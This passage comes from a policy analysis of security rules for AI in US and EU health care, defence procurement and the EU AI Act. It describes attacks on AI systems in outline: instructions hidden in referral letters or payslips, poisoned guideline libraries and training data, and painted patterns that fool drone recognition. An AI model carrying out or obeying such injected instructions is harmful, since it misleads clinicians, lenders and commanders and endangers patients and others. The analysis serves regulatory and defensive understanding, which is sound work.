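Clinical note tools draft the record from the audio of a consultation or from a patient's file. They count as documentation aids as long as they do not diagnose or recommend treatment. But a referral letter could contain a hidden instruction for the tool to write "no known allergies", and a doctor might later prescribe based on that note.

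General chatbots usually fall outside medical device rules because device status depends on what the maker intends the product for. A chatbot sold to answer all kinds of questions does not become a device when a doctor asks it about a drug interaction.

Since 2016, a statute has exempted decision-support software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images is not exempt, so a tool that reads scans does not qualify, but one that suggests treatments from a patient's notes and published guidelines might. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA has been relaxing its oversight of tools whose output clinicians can check for themselves, in order to support innovation.

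The exemption is based on the clinician acting as the safeguard, which works better against accidents than against attacks. A doctor may spot a strange dose if the tool shows a guideline that contradicts it. But if an attacker has planted a false guideline in the tool's library, the recommendation will match the guideline, and the doctor's review may only increase confidence in the wrong recommendation.

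The last group is models that a hospital builds for its own use. The duties in section 524B begin with an application to the FDA, and a hospital that never seeks to market its model may never file one. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports his argument that these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated, and three experts whom RAPS interviewed agreed.

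The boundary between medical devices and other software depends on a product's medical purpose, which is a poor guide to how exposed it is to attack. A notes tool that reads letters from anyone may be much easier to attack than a scan reader connected to one scanner. There is still a reasonable argument for keeping the boundary tight, since a full device review for every note-taking tool would be slow and expensive. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA not to use the word "device" for functions outside the statutory definition.

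### What privacy law and accreditation add

Most US health providers and insurers, and the suppliers that handle patient data for them, must also follow the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). They must analyse the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic health information that identifies patients, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The FDA leaves this subject largely to HIPAA. In a footnote to its 2026 guidance, it says it generally does not treat a loss of confidential health information as a direct effect on a device's safety.

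The Security Rule applies whether or not a tool is a device, so it covers a company that runs a notes tool for a hospital. It is relevant when an injection makes the tool send out patient files or an intruder alters scans on the hospital's network, because both compromise patient data.

But like the US rules on bank customers' data, HIPAA does not protect the accuracy of a model's output. If an attacker poisons some of the public images used to train a model, and those images identify nobody, the model could give wrong diagnoses in every hospital that uses it, even though the attack touched no data that HIPAA covers. The same is true of a false guideline in a decision-support library.

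In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed a stricter Security Rule. Hospitals would have to keep an inventory of their technology, scan for vulnerabilities at least every six months and run a penetration test at least once a year. The department also said it would expect the inventory and the risk analysis to cover AI tools that handle patient data. The inventory would help hospitals that have lost track of which tools their staff use. But as at a bank, the penetration testers might never try to mislead the AI. The proposal is not binding unless the department adopts it as a final rule.

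In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on the responsible use of AI. Under the guidance, hospitals should set up governance for AI, protect data, monitor the quality of their tools and report safety problems. The guidance is voluntary, but it may be useful for note-taking tools and models that hospitals build themselves, because it covers hospitals as users of AI, whether or not the FDA has reviewed the product.

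### What the EU's device regulations say about security

The EU's two main laws on medical devices are the Medical Devices Regulation and the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation, which covers tests on samples such as blood. Both date from 2017, are binding, and have short security requirements.

Makers must develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of risk management, including information security. They must state the minimum IT security measures users need to run the software as intended, including protection against unauthorised access. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, makers must also protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them working properly. EU guidance from 2019 explains these duties in more detail, mainly in terms of conventional computer security.

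Before most software that informs diagnosis or treatment can go on sale in the EU, a notified body must check the maker's evidence. Notified bodies are independent organisations that EU governments designate to assess products. The EU regulations cover more decision support than the US rules because they have no equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a clinician can review. They also cover some models that hospitals build for themselves. A hospital can avoid the notified body's check if it meets certain conditions, such as showing that no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs, but its model must still satisfy the general safety requirements, including those on security. A general chatbot can still fall outside the regulations, because device status in the EU also depends on the maker's stated purpose.

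### Are the device rules enough?

On 7 May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to keep medical devices under the AI Act's high-risk duties, which will apply to them from 2028. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the European manufacturers' trade association MedTech Europe objects that the device regulations already set rigorous requirements for safety and performance. It argues that a second set of rules adds complexity and paperwork without raising the standard, and could delay patients' access to new technology.

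The argument has some force. "State of the art" is a flexible phrase, and researchers have known about adversarial examples for more than a decade, so a notified body could reasonably conclude that a maker who never tested for them has not met the current state of the art. This reading would need no new law, and the requirement would change as research advances.

But a maker could just as reasonably read the regulations as requiring only ordinary computer security. Their most specific language concerns unauthorised access, which some attacks on learned models don't involve. A patient who sends a doctored photograph to a skin-cancer app is using it as the maker allows, and someone who plants false images in a public data set may never access the maker's systems. If the law leaves each notified body to infer that these attacks count, one may ask for tests and another may not.

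MedTech Europe wants the EU to put the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the device regulations, which are already under revision, so that makers face a single assessment. This is a narrower request than its claim about existing rules suggests. The change would address the duplicated paperwork, but it would protect patients equally well only if the revised regulations kept the explicit duty to deal with attacks on the model.

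## What must defence ministries and their contractors do?

A defence ministry buys AI, uses it and writes most of its own rules for it. No outside agency vets its target-recognition software the way the FDA vets software that reads medical scans, and the EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Security duties come mainly from internal policy, which binds the ministry's staff but which outsiders can rarely enforce, and from purchase contracts, which bind suppliers. A supplier that breaks its contract can lose its payment or be sued.

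In the United States, Congress sets defence policy each year through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, has two sections on AI security. Section 1512 covers the internal policy of the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, and section 1513 covers contracts. Both direct the Secretary of Defense to act, so neither obliges a company to do anything until the department does.

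### What Congress ordered

Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gives the U.S. defence department 180 days to adopt a single policy on the security of all its AI. The policy must cover a system's whole life, require training for staff to spot weaknesses specific to AI, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The department must also review how well its current practices work and report the findings to Congress.

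The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the defense department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. The department must then amend its contract rulebook, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), or take "other similar action", to make contractors follow the framework.

| | Section 1512 | Section 1513 |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | A policy for the department | A framework, then contract terms for suppliers |
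| Threats listed | Malicious code hidden in model files, model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks, supply chain attacks | Insiders, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, adversarial tampering, exposure or theft of systems and data |
| Duties with a deadline | Policy by 16 June 2026, report on the review by 31 August 2026 | Status update to Congress by 16 June 2026 |
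| Duties without one | None of the main ones | The framework and the contract terms |

Only section 1512 lists prompt injection, and only section 1513 lists data poisoning. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) nevertheless places data poisoning under section 1512. Poisoned data could still count as a supply chain attack under that section.

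Neither list includes evasion, which is probably the attack that an army using image recognition should worry about most. For example, an enemy could paint a pattern on the roofs of its trucks that makes a drone's software classify them as buses. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *CMMC for AI?* (2026), describes adversarial tampering as deliberately compromising hardware, software, data or processes, and the painted pattern compromises none of these. The department could still include evasion, because the lists are open-ended and section 1512 also calls for resilience against "unauthorized manipulation", but Congress has not told it to do so.

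### Which contractors, and how does CMMC come in?

Section 1513 applies to "covered entities", which are organisations that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department under a contract or other agreement. The AI must be a system the department has acquired. The definition covers the system's source code, training data, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the software used to evaluate it. This is broader than the FDA's software bill of materials.

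A cloud company that hosts a model for the Army is a covered entity. A shipbuilder that uses a commercial chatbot to summarise its own engineering files probably isn't, even if an injected instruction could make it leak submarine plans, because the department never acquired the chatbot. Subcontractors are less clearly covered, because the definition refers to an agreement with the department, and a small company that trains a model for a larger contractor may not have one. The contract rule could require the larger company to pass the duties down to its subcontractors.

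Congress wants the department to build the framework as an extension of existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive government information on their own computers. Depending on how sensitive the information is, contractors assess themselves, hire an accredited assessor or undergo a government assessment. For most information that is sensitive but unclassified, the assessment uses 110 security requirements from a NIST publication, covering areas such as passwords, access and incident response.

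Using CMMC would spare companies a second scheme, and it would help against threats such as model theft. It is poorly suited to preventing evasion, for the same reason as the US rules on bank customers' data. A contractor could keep intruders out of its network and still deliver a drone that can be tricked into mistaking trucks for buses.

The second phase of CMMC would have made outside assessments compulsory for many contractors from 10 November 2026. The department suspended it in July, after government research suggested that the phase would drive many companies out of defence work (SC Media, *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements*, 2026). By September the department was reviewing more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). In December a Florida assessment firm sued, arguing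 that the department had bypassed public rulemaking (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, 2026).

Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*, notes that the department can still require self-assessments and that contractors must still protect controlled information. A false self-assessment can be expensive, since the Justice Department can sue companies that take government money while misstating their compliance. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes a steady run of settlements over cybersecurity terms in 2025. But the threat of a lawsuit works best when a contract is specific, because it is easier to prove that a company did not install a required control than that it tested a model too gently.

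### Protection scaled to the attacker

The US bank examiners' framework rates an AI system largely by what could go wrong if it failed. In section 1513, Congress also considers who would want to attack it. Security must be proportional to the risk to national security or foreign policy if someone stole or tampered with the technology. The department must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which may interest attackers most. The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that for "national security systems", the legal term for government computers used for purposes such as intelligence, weapons and military command.

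This makes sense as a defence against theft. A foreign intelligence service has far more time, money and skill than a payslip forger, and would gain a great deal from a copy of a leading model. But a model's capability is a poor guide to its risk of other attacks. The recognition software on a cheap drone may be small, years old and not worth stealing for its own sake, but an enemy targeted by the drone has a strong reason to learn how to fool it. If the department applied the priority literally, its largest language models would get the best protection and some of its most frequently attacked models would get much less.

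### Security against speed

Congress also told the department to weigh the cost of slowing AI development and deployment against the benefits of extra security for contractors. Any requirements must be tailored as narrowly as practicable to each contractor's work. The US bank agencies and the FDA also try to avoid needless burdens, but section 1513 explicitly requires the department to consider delay.

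The department's leaders soon showed that they favoured speed. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast section 1513 with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January, which states that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They expect that Congress will have to press for a serious cost-benefit analysis. Courtney's Naval Postgraduate School paper, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, also compares the memo with the law's security duties. The memo includes a "model parity" target, under which the newest commercial models should reach military users within 30 days of public release.

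Fast approval can improve security, because new models often resist known attacks better than the ones they replace. But a new model may also have new weaknesses, and 30 days is a short time to find them in a system that will read intelligence reports or operate other software. Some of the pressure to test comes from the armed forces. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Harper, 2026) quotes an Army official who wants AI agents to defend the Army's networks but worries that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed."

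### What has the department delivered?

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of the policy, the status update or the review. The department may still have met its deadlines, because the law requires it to send the two reports to congressional committees, not to publish them, and it could have issued the policy internally. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reported that the review was still outstanding about three weeks before it was due. Contractors have no published statement of what the department now considers adequate.

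The department has issued other AI policies that are easy to confuse with these. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance on how staff build software with AI took effect on 8 September. *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November a senior official described AI as a "fundamental requirement" of that training. This fits another section of the 2026 act, which gives the department a year to add AI to its cybersecurity courses.

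There is no sign of a contract rule under section 1513 either, and one may be years away. NDAA provisions that depend on changes to the contract rules can take two to four years or longer to come into effect, according to Greenberg Traurig's *The Substantial Impact of the Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. On that estimate, the AI rule would take effect at the end of 2027 at the earliest. CMMC took about six years from the act that began it to its first appearance in contracts, and at that pace the AI rule would arrive in late 2031. The department can write security terms into individual contracts in the meantime, but each supplier's duties would then depend on its own contract.

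The act for fiscal 2027 could add to these duties. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, which will become law only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a trial of automated tools for managing the security of data in AI systems. Such tools can show who has access to training data, which helps against leaks and some poisoning but would not solve the problem with the trucks.

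An earlier House draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, went further. It proposed a central programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which contractors and subcontractors could use with protection from retaliation. Its definition of a vulnerability was broad enough to include evasion. If a problem needed a department-wide response, the department would have to confirm that its fixes were in place before continuing to use the system. A separate bipartisan Senate bill would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026).

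### How the US military tests AI

Armed forces have long tested equipment against an opponent who fights back, which gives defence a head start over banks and hospitals. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires tests to show that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries" who take practicable countermeasures. Painting a truck roof is such a countermeasure, so the directive covers evasion, though it doesn't use the word. But it applies only to weapons, and senior officials can waive its review process in urgent cases. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

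For AI more generally, the department has separate guidance for two kinds of testing. A February 2025 guidebook explains developmental testing of AI, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. A December 2024 manual covers operational testing, in which ordinary troops use a system under realistic conditions. Neither document sets a robust accuracy or attack success rate that every system must meet. Each programme sets its own thresholds, which is reasonable for equipment as different as a drone and a translation tool, but allows a programme in a hurry to set lenient ones.

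In July 2025 the department's chief information officer added an AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide. A senior official must generally grant a military computer system an authorisation to operate, after weighing its security risks. The guide adapts this process to AI, starting from the NIST security controls that the department already uses. The process has more force than SR 26-2 does for US banks, because a system without authorisation should not be running. But the official may still accept a known weakness because commanders need the tool.

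Section 1533 of the 2026 act also requires a standard method for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing and security. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the method isn't due until June 2027, and the assessments of major systems not until January 2028. A system counts as major only if it is no longer in research or testing and at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A targeting aid with 40 users could therefore escape compulsory assessment, even if an enemy had strong reason to attack it.

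Testing also requires staff. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing by about half. Congress has since protected part of the testing capacity through Section 1507 of the 2026 act, which bars the department from eliminating certain red teams (groups that play the enemy in tests) unless it first gives Congress a certification.

### From GARD to SABER

The military's research agency, DARPA, began the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. Its researchers looked for defences that would work against whole classes of attack, mainly on models that interpret images and other sensor data. They did not find a general defence. The programme's more lasting results were tools for measuring robustness, including Armory, a test bed for running the same attacks on different defences, and additions to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox,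 a collection of attacks and defences that IBM had started. DARPA released these tools publicly, and in 2024 it began handing GARD's results to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office. That office's test tools now include a public version of the toolbox adapted for military use.

GARD's experiments mostly used research models and data sets, so they did not show how well attacks would work in the field. A printed pattern that fools a model in a clean digital image may fail at 300 metres in dust, or work only from one angle. Attacks may also be more effective in the field than in the experiments, since an enemy can combine the pattern with radio jamming or a network intrusion.

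DARPA's current programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to estimate how often attacks on the AI model itself succeed in realistic use. Launched in 2025, it aims to build a red team that attacks AI-enabled drones and ground vehicles as an enemy would, combining poisoned data, physical adversarial examples and model extraction with electronic and cyber attacks. But SABER is a research programme and does not require other programmes to submit their systems for testing. A red team of this type can also examine only a few systems at a time.

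### Britain and NATO

The UK Ministry of Defence published its main rules in November 2024 in one directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. It turns the ministry's five ethical principles for AI into instructions for the people who develop, buy and use AI. One principle, reliability, requires systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The directive also makes named senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the ministry. It is internal policy, so it applies to suppliers through their contracts. A separate scheme, Defence Cyber Certification, checks suppliers' general computer security, much as CMMC does.

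The word "demonstrably" usefully puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to use the system. The British approach also gives one officer a reason to ask about safety, ethics and attacks together, while a US programme manager has to assemble the answer from several documents. But JSP 936 has no common pass mark either, so two British teams could demonstrate robustness with very different tests.

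NATO's principles are broader still. In 2021 the allies agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence. One of them, reliability, calls for testing the security and robustness of AI within well-defined uses and throughout its life. The wording closely follows the US department's principles of 2020. NATO can't force a member to reject a weak system, and members do most of their own buying. In a revised strategy of 2024 the allies said they wanted a shared network for testing AI. Such a network could matter in joint operations, where a British commander may act on a target identified by American software and have no easy way to check how that software was tested.

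### Should the findings stay secret?

The case for secrecy is stronger in defence than in finance or health. If a test shows that a paint pattern hides a truck from a drone, publishing the result gives the enemy the pattern. Retraining the model may take months, and the fix may not last. Test plans can also reveal what a country knows about its enemies' methods. The military therefore has good reason to keep some results and some threat models secret.

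These reasons are weaker when the model is commercial. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Banks and hospitals use models from some of the same companies. If a military red team finds a prompt injection that works on one of these models, a similar injection may work on a bank's payslip assistant, as the CAISI contest suggests. Criminals may discover it independently while the people who already know about it are forbidden to warn the bank.

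Congress has allowed for some information sharing. Section 6601 of the 2026 act requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* notes that the agency will share it with private companies in unclassified and classified forms. The House's proposed incident programme would produce an unclassified report every year, with a classified annex if necessary. But a hospital couldn't learn from guidance or yearly totals whether the model it uses had failed a test, and neither section 1512 nor section 1513 requires the department to tell the model's maker about a failure.

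In GARD, DARPA published the test tools without publishing the weaknesses of any weapon, which suggests that defence ministries can keep results secret without hiding their test methods or using a separate vocabulary. If the department found a weakness in a commercial model, it could tell the maker in confidence, and the maker could strengthen the model for all its customers. A bank using the model would then be safer even if it never heard of the test, but it would have no evidence from the test to show its examiner.

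## What does the EU AI Act require across sectors?

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets the same rules for banks, hospitals and most other organisations. It is binding and explicitly mentions attacks on AI models. Its strictest duties concern high-risk AI systems and fall mainly on providers. A system can be high-risk because of its role in a product that needs an outside check under EU safety law, as many medical devices do, or because its use is on a list that includes hiring, policing and scoring individuals' credit. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model counts as the provider.

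The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, EU lawmakers postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, and the first now take effect in December 2027.

### Robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15

Article 15, which contains the Act's security duties, requires providers to design high-risk systems that achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the official text.

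Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backups. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) conclude in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that adversarial robustness belongs mostly under the Act's cybersecurity duty, not its robustness duty. This could confuse buyers, because a supplier could give a hospital a thorough report on robustness in the Act's sense, with tests on blurred scans and failing servers, without having tried a single adversarial example.

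Under paragraph 5, a provider's technical measures must address the following, "where appropriate":

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components that go into a new model
- adversarial examples, or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The list includes evasion, which is missing from both sections on AI security in the US defence act. It does not mention prompt injection, but a hidden instruction in a payslip is arguably an input "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and Nolte and colleagues read the list as open-ended. It is hard to argue that a loan applicant who uploads a payslip is an authorised user rather than an "unauthorised" third party, because paragraph 5 explicitly includes adversarial examples, which attackers often submit through the ordinary input channel.

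The word "appropriate" gives providers a lot of discretion. A lender that trains a model only on its own locked records could reasonably decide that it needs few measures against data poisoning. Another lender could decide that adversarial testing isn't appropriate because nobody has attacked its model yet, and nothing in Article 15 clearly rules this out. Other articles narrow the choice somewhat by requiring providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art and to ensure that any remaining risk is acceptable. Still, Article 15 in effect lists attacks and requires providers to consider them, without setting a test method or pass mark.

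Paragraph 2 of Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other performance metrics, but it doesn't mention cybersecurity, which covers most attacks. Buyers should still get some evidence, because Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider tested it. A hospital would therefore get information that US device rules don't require a maker to give it, although the provider could choose a test that its system does well on.

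### Gaps in the wording

Nolte and colleagues point out that systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attackers, which suggests a slightly lower standard for attacks. A possible reason is that providers have more control over their own errors than over what strangers do. That is a fair argument against requiring immunity from skilled intruders, but it does little to excuse a provider whose system misses an easily foreseen attack, such as white text on a white payslip.

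Another gap is that researchers mostly test models, while Article 15 covers whole systems. Nolte and colleagues think a provider must assess each component and then combine the results. Safeguards outside the model, such as a filter in ordinary program code, would then count, but Article 15 has no rule for combining the results.

The choice of metric can also hide an attack's effect. Testers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy under attack, and the Act lets providers choose the accuracy metric. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans, of which 50 show a tumour. It detects 45 of the tumours and correctly classifies 935 of the 950 scans without one. An attack then makes the model miss 40 of the 45 tumours it had detected. A provider that reported only overall accuracy would show a fall from 98% to 94%, while the share of tumours detected would have fallen from 90% to 10%.

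The Act does not define several of its terms. Nolte and colleagues ask how much a system's resistance may vary before its performance stops being "consistent". "Model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning, and could refer to programming errors or to any weakness that an attacker can exploit. Nolte and colleagues propose counting a vulnerability as "AI-specific" if it would disappear when the model was replaced with fixed rules written by people. The hidden instruction in the payslip meets this test, since a simple form reader would not obey it, but a stolen administrator password does not.

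Finally, paragraph 4 calls for technical and organisational measures, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical ones. Some of the best protections against data poisoning are organisational, such as limiting who may edit the training data. The Act partly makes up for this omission by requiring deployers to take both kinds of measures to ensure they follow a system's instructions for use.

These are problems of interpretation, and standards, Commission guidelines or court decisions could settle most of them. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data from practice.

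### The most capable models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough that their misuse or failure could do large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must carry out and document adversarial testing and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". These duties have applied since August 2025, and lawmakers did not change them in 2026.

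Nolte and colleagues considered whether "adequate" requires less than the "appropriate" level in Article 15. They found that the German, French, Spanish and Italian versions each use the same word for both, which suggests no difference. They also found no duty to make these models robust to accidental problems, such as noisy data.

A bank should not rely on Article 55 tests to show that its own assistant is safe. These tests are meant to find systemic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, and a model that passes them can still follow instructions hidden in a doctored payslip. If the bank builds a high-risk system on the model, Article 15 also applies to that system.

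The 2026 regulation may help the bank run its own tests. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs, and lawmakers have now added fines for failing to do so. US banking agencies, by contrast, accept that a vendor may withhold its code and methods.

A bank can also become a provider by turning someone else's general chatbot into a credit-scoring system. The chatbot's original provider must then disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the bank targeted access for testing. But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough to do this.

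### One law, three answers

| AI system | Position under the AI Act | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's credit-scoring model for individuals | High-risk, as a listed use | From 2 December 2027 |
| A bank's fraud detector | Usually not high-risk | No date |
| A scan reader that needs a notified body's check | High-risk, as a regulated product | From 2 August 2028 |
| A hospital's note-taking tool with no medical purpose | Usually not high-risk | No date |
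| Target-recognition software for military use only | Outside the Act | No date |

The original dates were August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The European Union says it delayed them because standards and national authorities were late. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the extra time doesn't materially reduce the work businesses must do.

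In finance, the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk because a wrong score can shut a person out of housing or a loan. The listing exempts systems that detect financial fraud, which makes sense if the aim is to protect borrowers. As a result, Article 15 doesn't require providers to test how well fraud detectors resist evasion, although thieves have a constant incentive to evade them. A bank may still have to include its detector in a test of its wider systems under DORA.

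The payslip assistant is a borderline case. A provider may declare that a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. A bank could argue that copying an income figure into a form is preparatory, even though a false figure may determine whether the applicant gets the loan. The bank would have to document its assessment before using the system, and authorities could ask to see it.

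A notified body examines many medical devices before launch, while the provider of a credit-scoring model assesses its own compliance. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as some face recognition, can require a notified body. A bank's weak testing may therefore go unnoticed until a supervisor asks about it.

The Act also exempts older systems from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly. For example, a maker that lawfully sells one unit of a scan reader before August 2028 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting those duties. The regulation doesn't settle whether retraining on new scans counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

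Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or uses them. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The Act can still apply to a translation tool sold to both an army and a hospital, because the tool is not exclusively military, though it is unlikely to be high-risk. A defence ministry that uses a leading commercial model may also benefit from Article 55, because that article's duties bind the company that puts the model on the EU market.

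### When product law can replace the AI Act

Medical device makers have complained about following two sets of rules. The new Article 2(13) offers them partial relief. It allows the Commission to limit specific AI Act duties for a product if the product's own safety law gives equivalent or better protection, and if the change doesn't lower the Act's overall level of protection. The Commission must set each limit in a delegated act, a detailed rule that it makes under powers from the European Parliament and the Council. It must do so by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties for devices begin. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either extends the period.

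Equivalence would be hard to show for attacks on models, because the device regulations mention neither data poisoning nor adversarial examples. In the recitals to the 2026 regulation, EU lawmakers also describe the AI Act as covering risks specific to AI, including attacks by third parties, "without duplicating" product law. If that is right, device law has little that could replace Article 15(5). Relief is easier to justify for quality management, where device makers already have detailed duties. The comparison would change if lawmakers wrote the AI Act's requirements into the device regulations, as MedTech Europe wants.

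Machinery received a fuller exemption. Lawmakers moved it to a different part of the Act's product list, so Article 15 no longer applies to it directly. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's high-risk duties, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A factory robot should end up with protection similar to that of AI that reads medical scans, but under machinery law.

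The stated reasons are the specific nature of the machinery sector and the need to simplify overlapping rules. Device makers could make much the same argument about their own sector. One difference is that the Machinery Regulation dates from 2023 and already has provisions on safety components that use machine learning, while the older device regulations have no comparable provisions.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for connected products, provides another shortcut. A high-risk AI system that meets that law's requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that the maker's declaration of conformity covers that part. This could help a company that sells credit-scoring software, but not a maker of medical devices, which fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

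### The draft standard, prEN 18282

A harmonised standard could settle much of what Article 15 leaves open. At the Commission's request, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted one on the cybersecurity of AI, prEN 18282. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), supports Article 15(5) and leaves conventional computer security to other standards.

The draft's clauses follow the order of a risk assessment. They cover the system's circumstances, its vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the resulting risks, then measures, testing and documentation. The clause on measures covers the five items in Article 15(5) and divides each into prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The draft defines a control as a measure to limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack over time.

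For example, a hospital could apply all five kinds of measure to an AI assistant that searches a library of clinical guidelines. It could restrict who can add documents (prevent) and look for guidelines that contradict the rest (detect). If it found a false one, it could take the library offline (respond) and restore a clean copy (resolve). It could also stop the assistant from placing prescriptions by itself, so that the next false guideline would do less harm (control).

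Some of the draft's definitions fill gaps in Article 15. Data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while in use, so it covers the hospital's library as well as training data. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, and the doctored payslip is an example of the indirect kind. The definition of an adversarial example is narrower because it requires a "small perturbation" of the input. A wig that fools a face-recognition check may change the input too much to qualify, but it could still count as model evasion, which has no such limit.

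A separate clause of about a page covers threats to generative AI, without the five-part division. That seems short, given that most new assistants use generative AI, although some of the other measures may also apply to it.

The two most important titles in the part on testing are "Attacker knowledge assumptions" and "Acceptance criteria". Article 15 has neither a threat model nor a pass mark. These clauses could supply both, or they could leave each provider to choose its own assumptions and criteria. The titles alone aren't enough to tell which, and the free sample ends in the definitions. The German standards body DIN sells the full text for at least €149.80, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

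Under a principle set out in the introduction, a provider can use another measure where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This could weaken any fixed requirement, but the flexibility is useful in a young field, since a defence that works for image classifiers may not exist for language models. The value of the justification depends on who reviews it. A notified body may challenge a device maker's reasons before the product goes on sale, while a lender that assesses its own scoring model doesn't have to convince anyone else at that stage.

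CEN and CENELEC submitted the draft standard, prEN 18282, for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, and the German enquiry ran until 15 July. Stakeholders in member countries can comment at this stage even if they don't belong to their national standards body, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). The result of the enquiry is unknown. An undated list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité shows prEN 18282 as under development, while a companion standard on quality management has already been published. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) marks the draft "Not Harmonized", so following it creates no legal presumption of compliance.

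Comments on prEN 18282 may not change its first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for late AI standards. If the enquiry is positive and CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, they hold the comments over for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a weak acceptance criterion that a hospital pointed out in June 2026 could still appear in the first edition.

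### Should each sector have its own standard?

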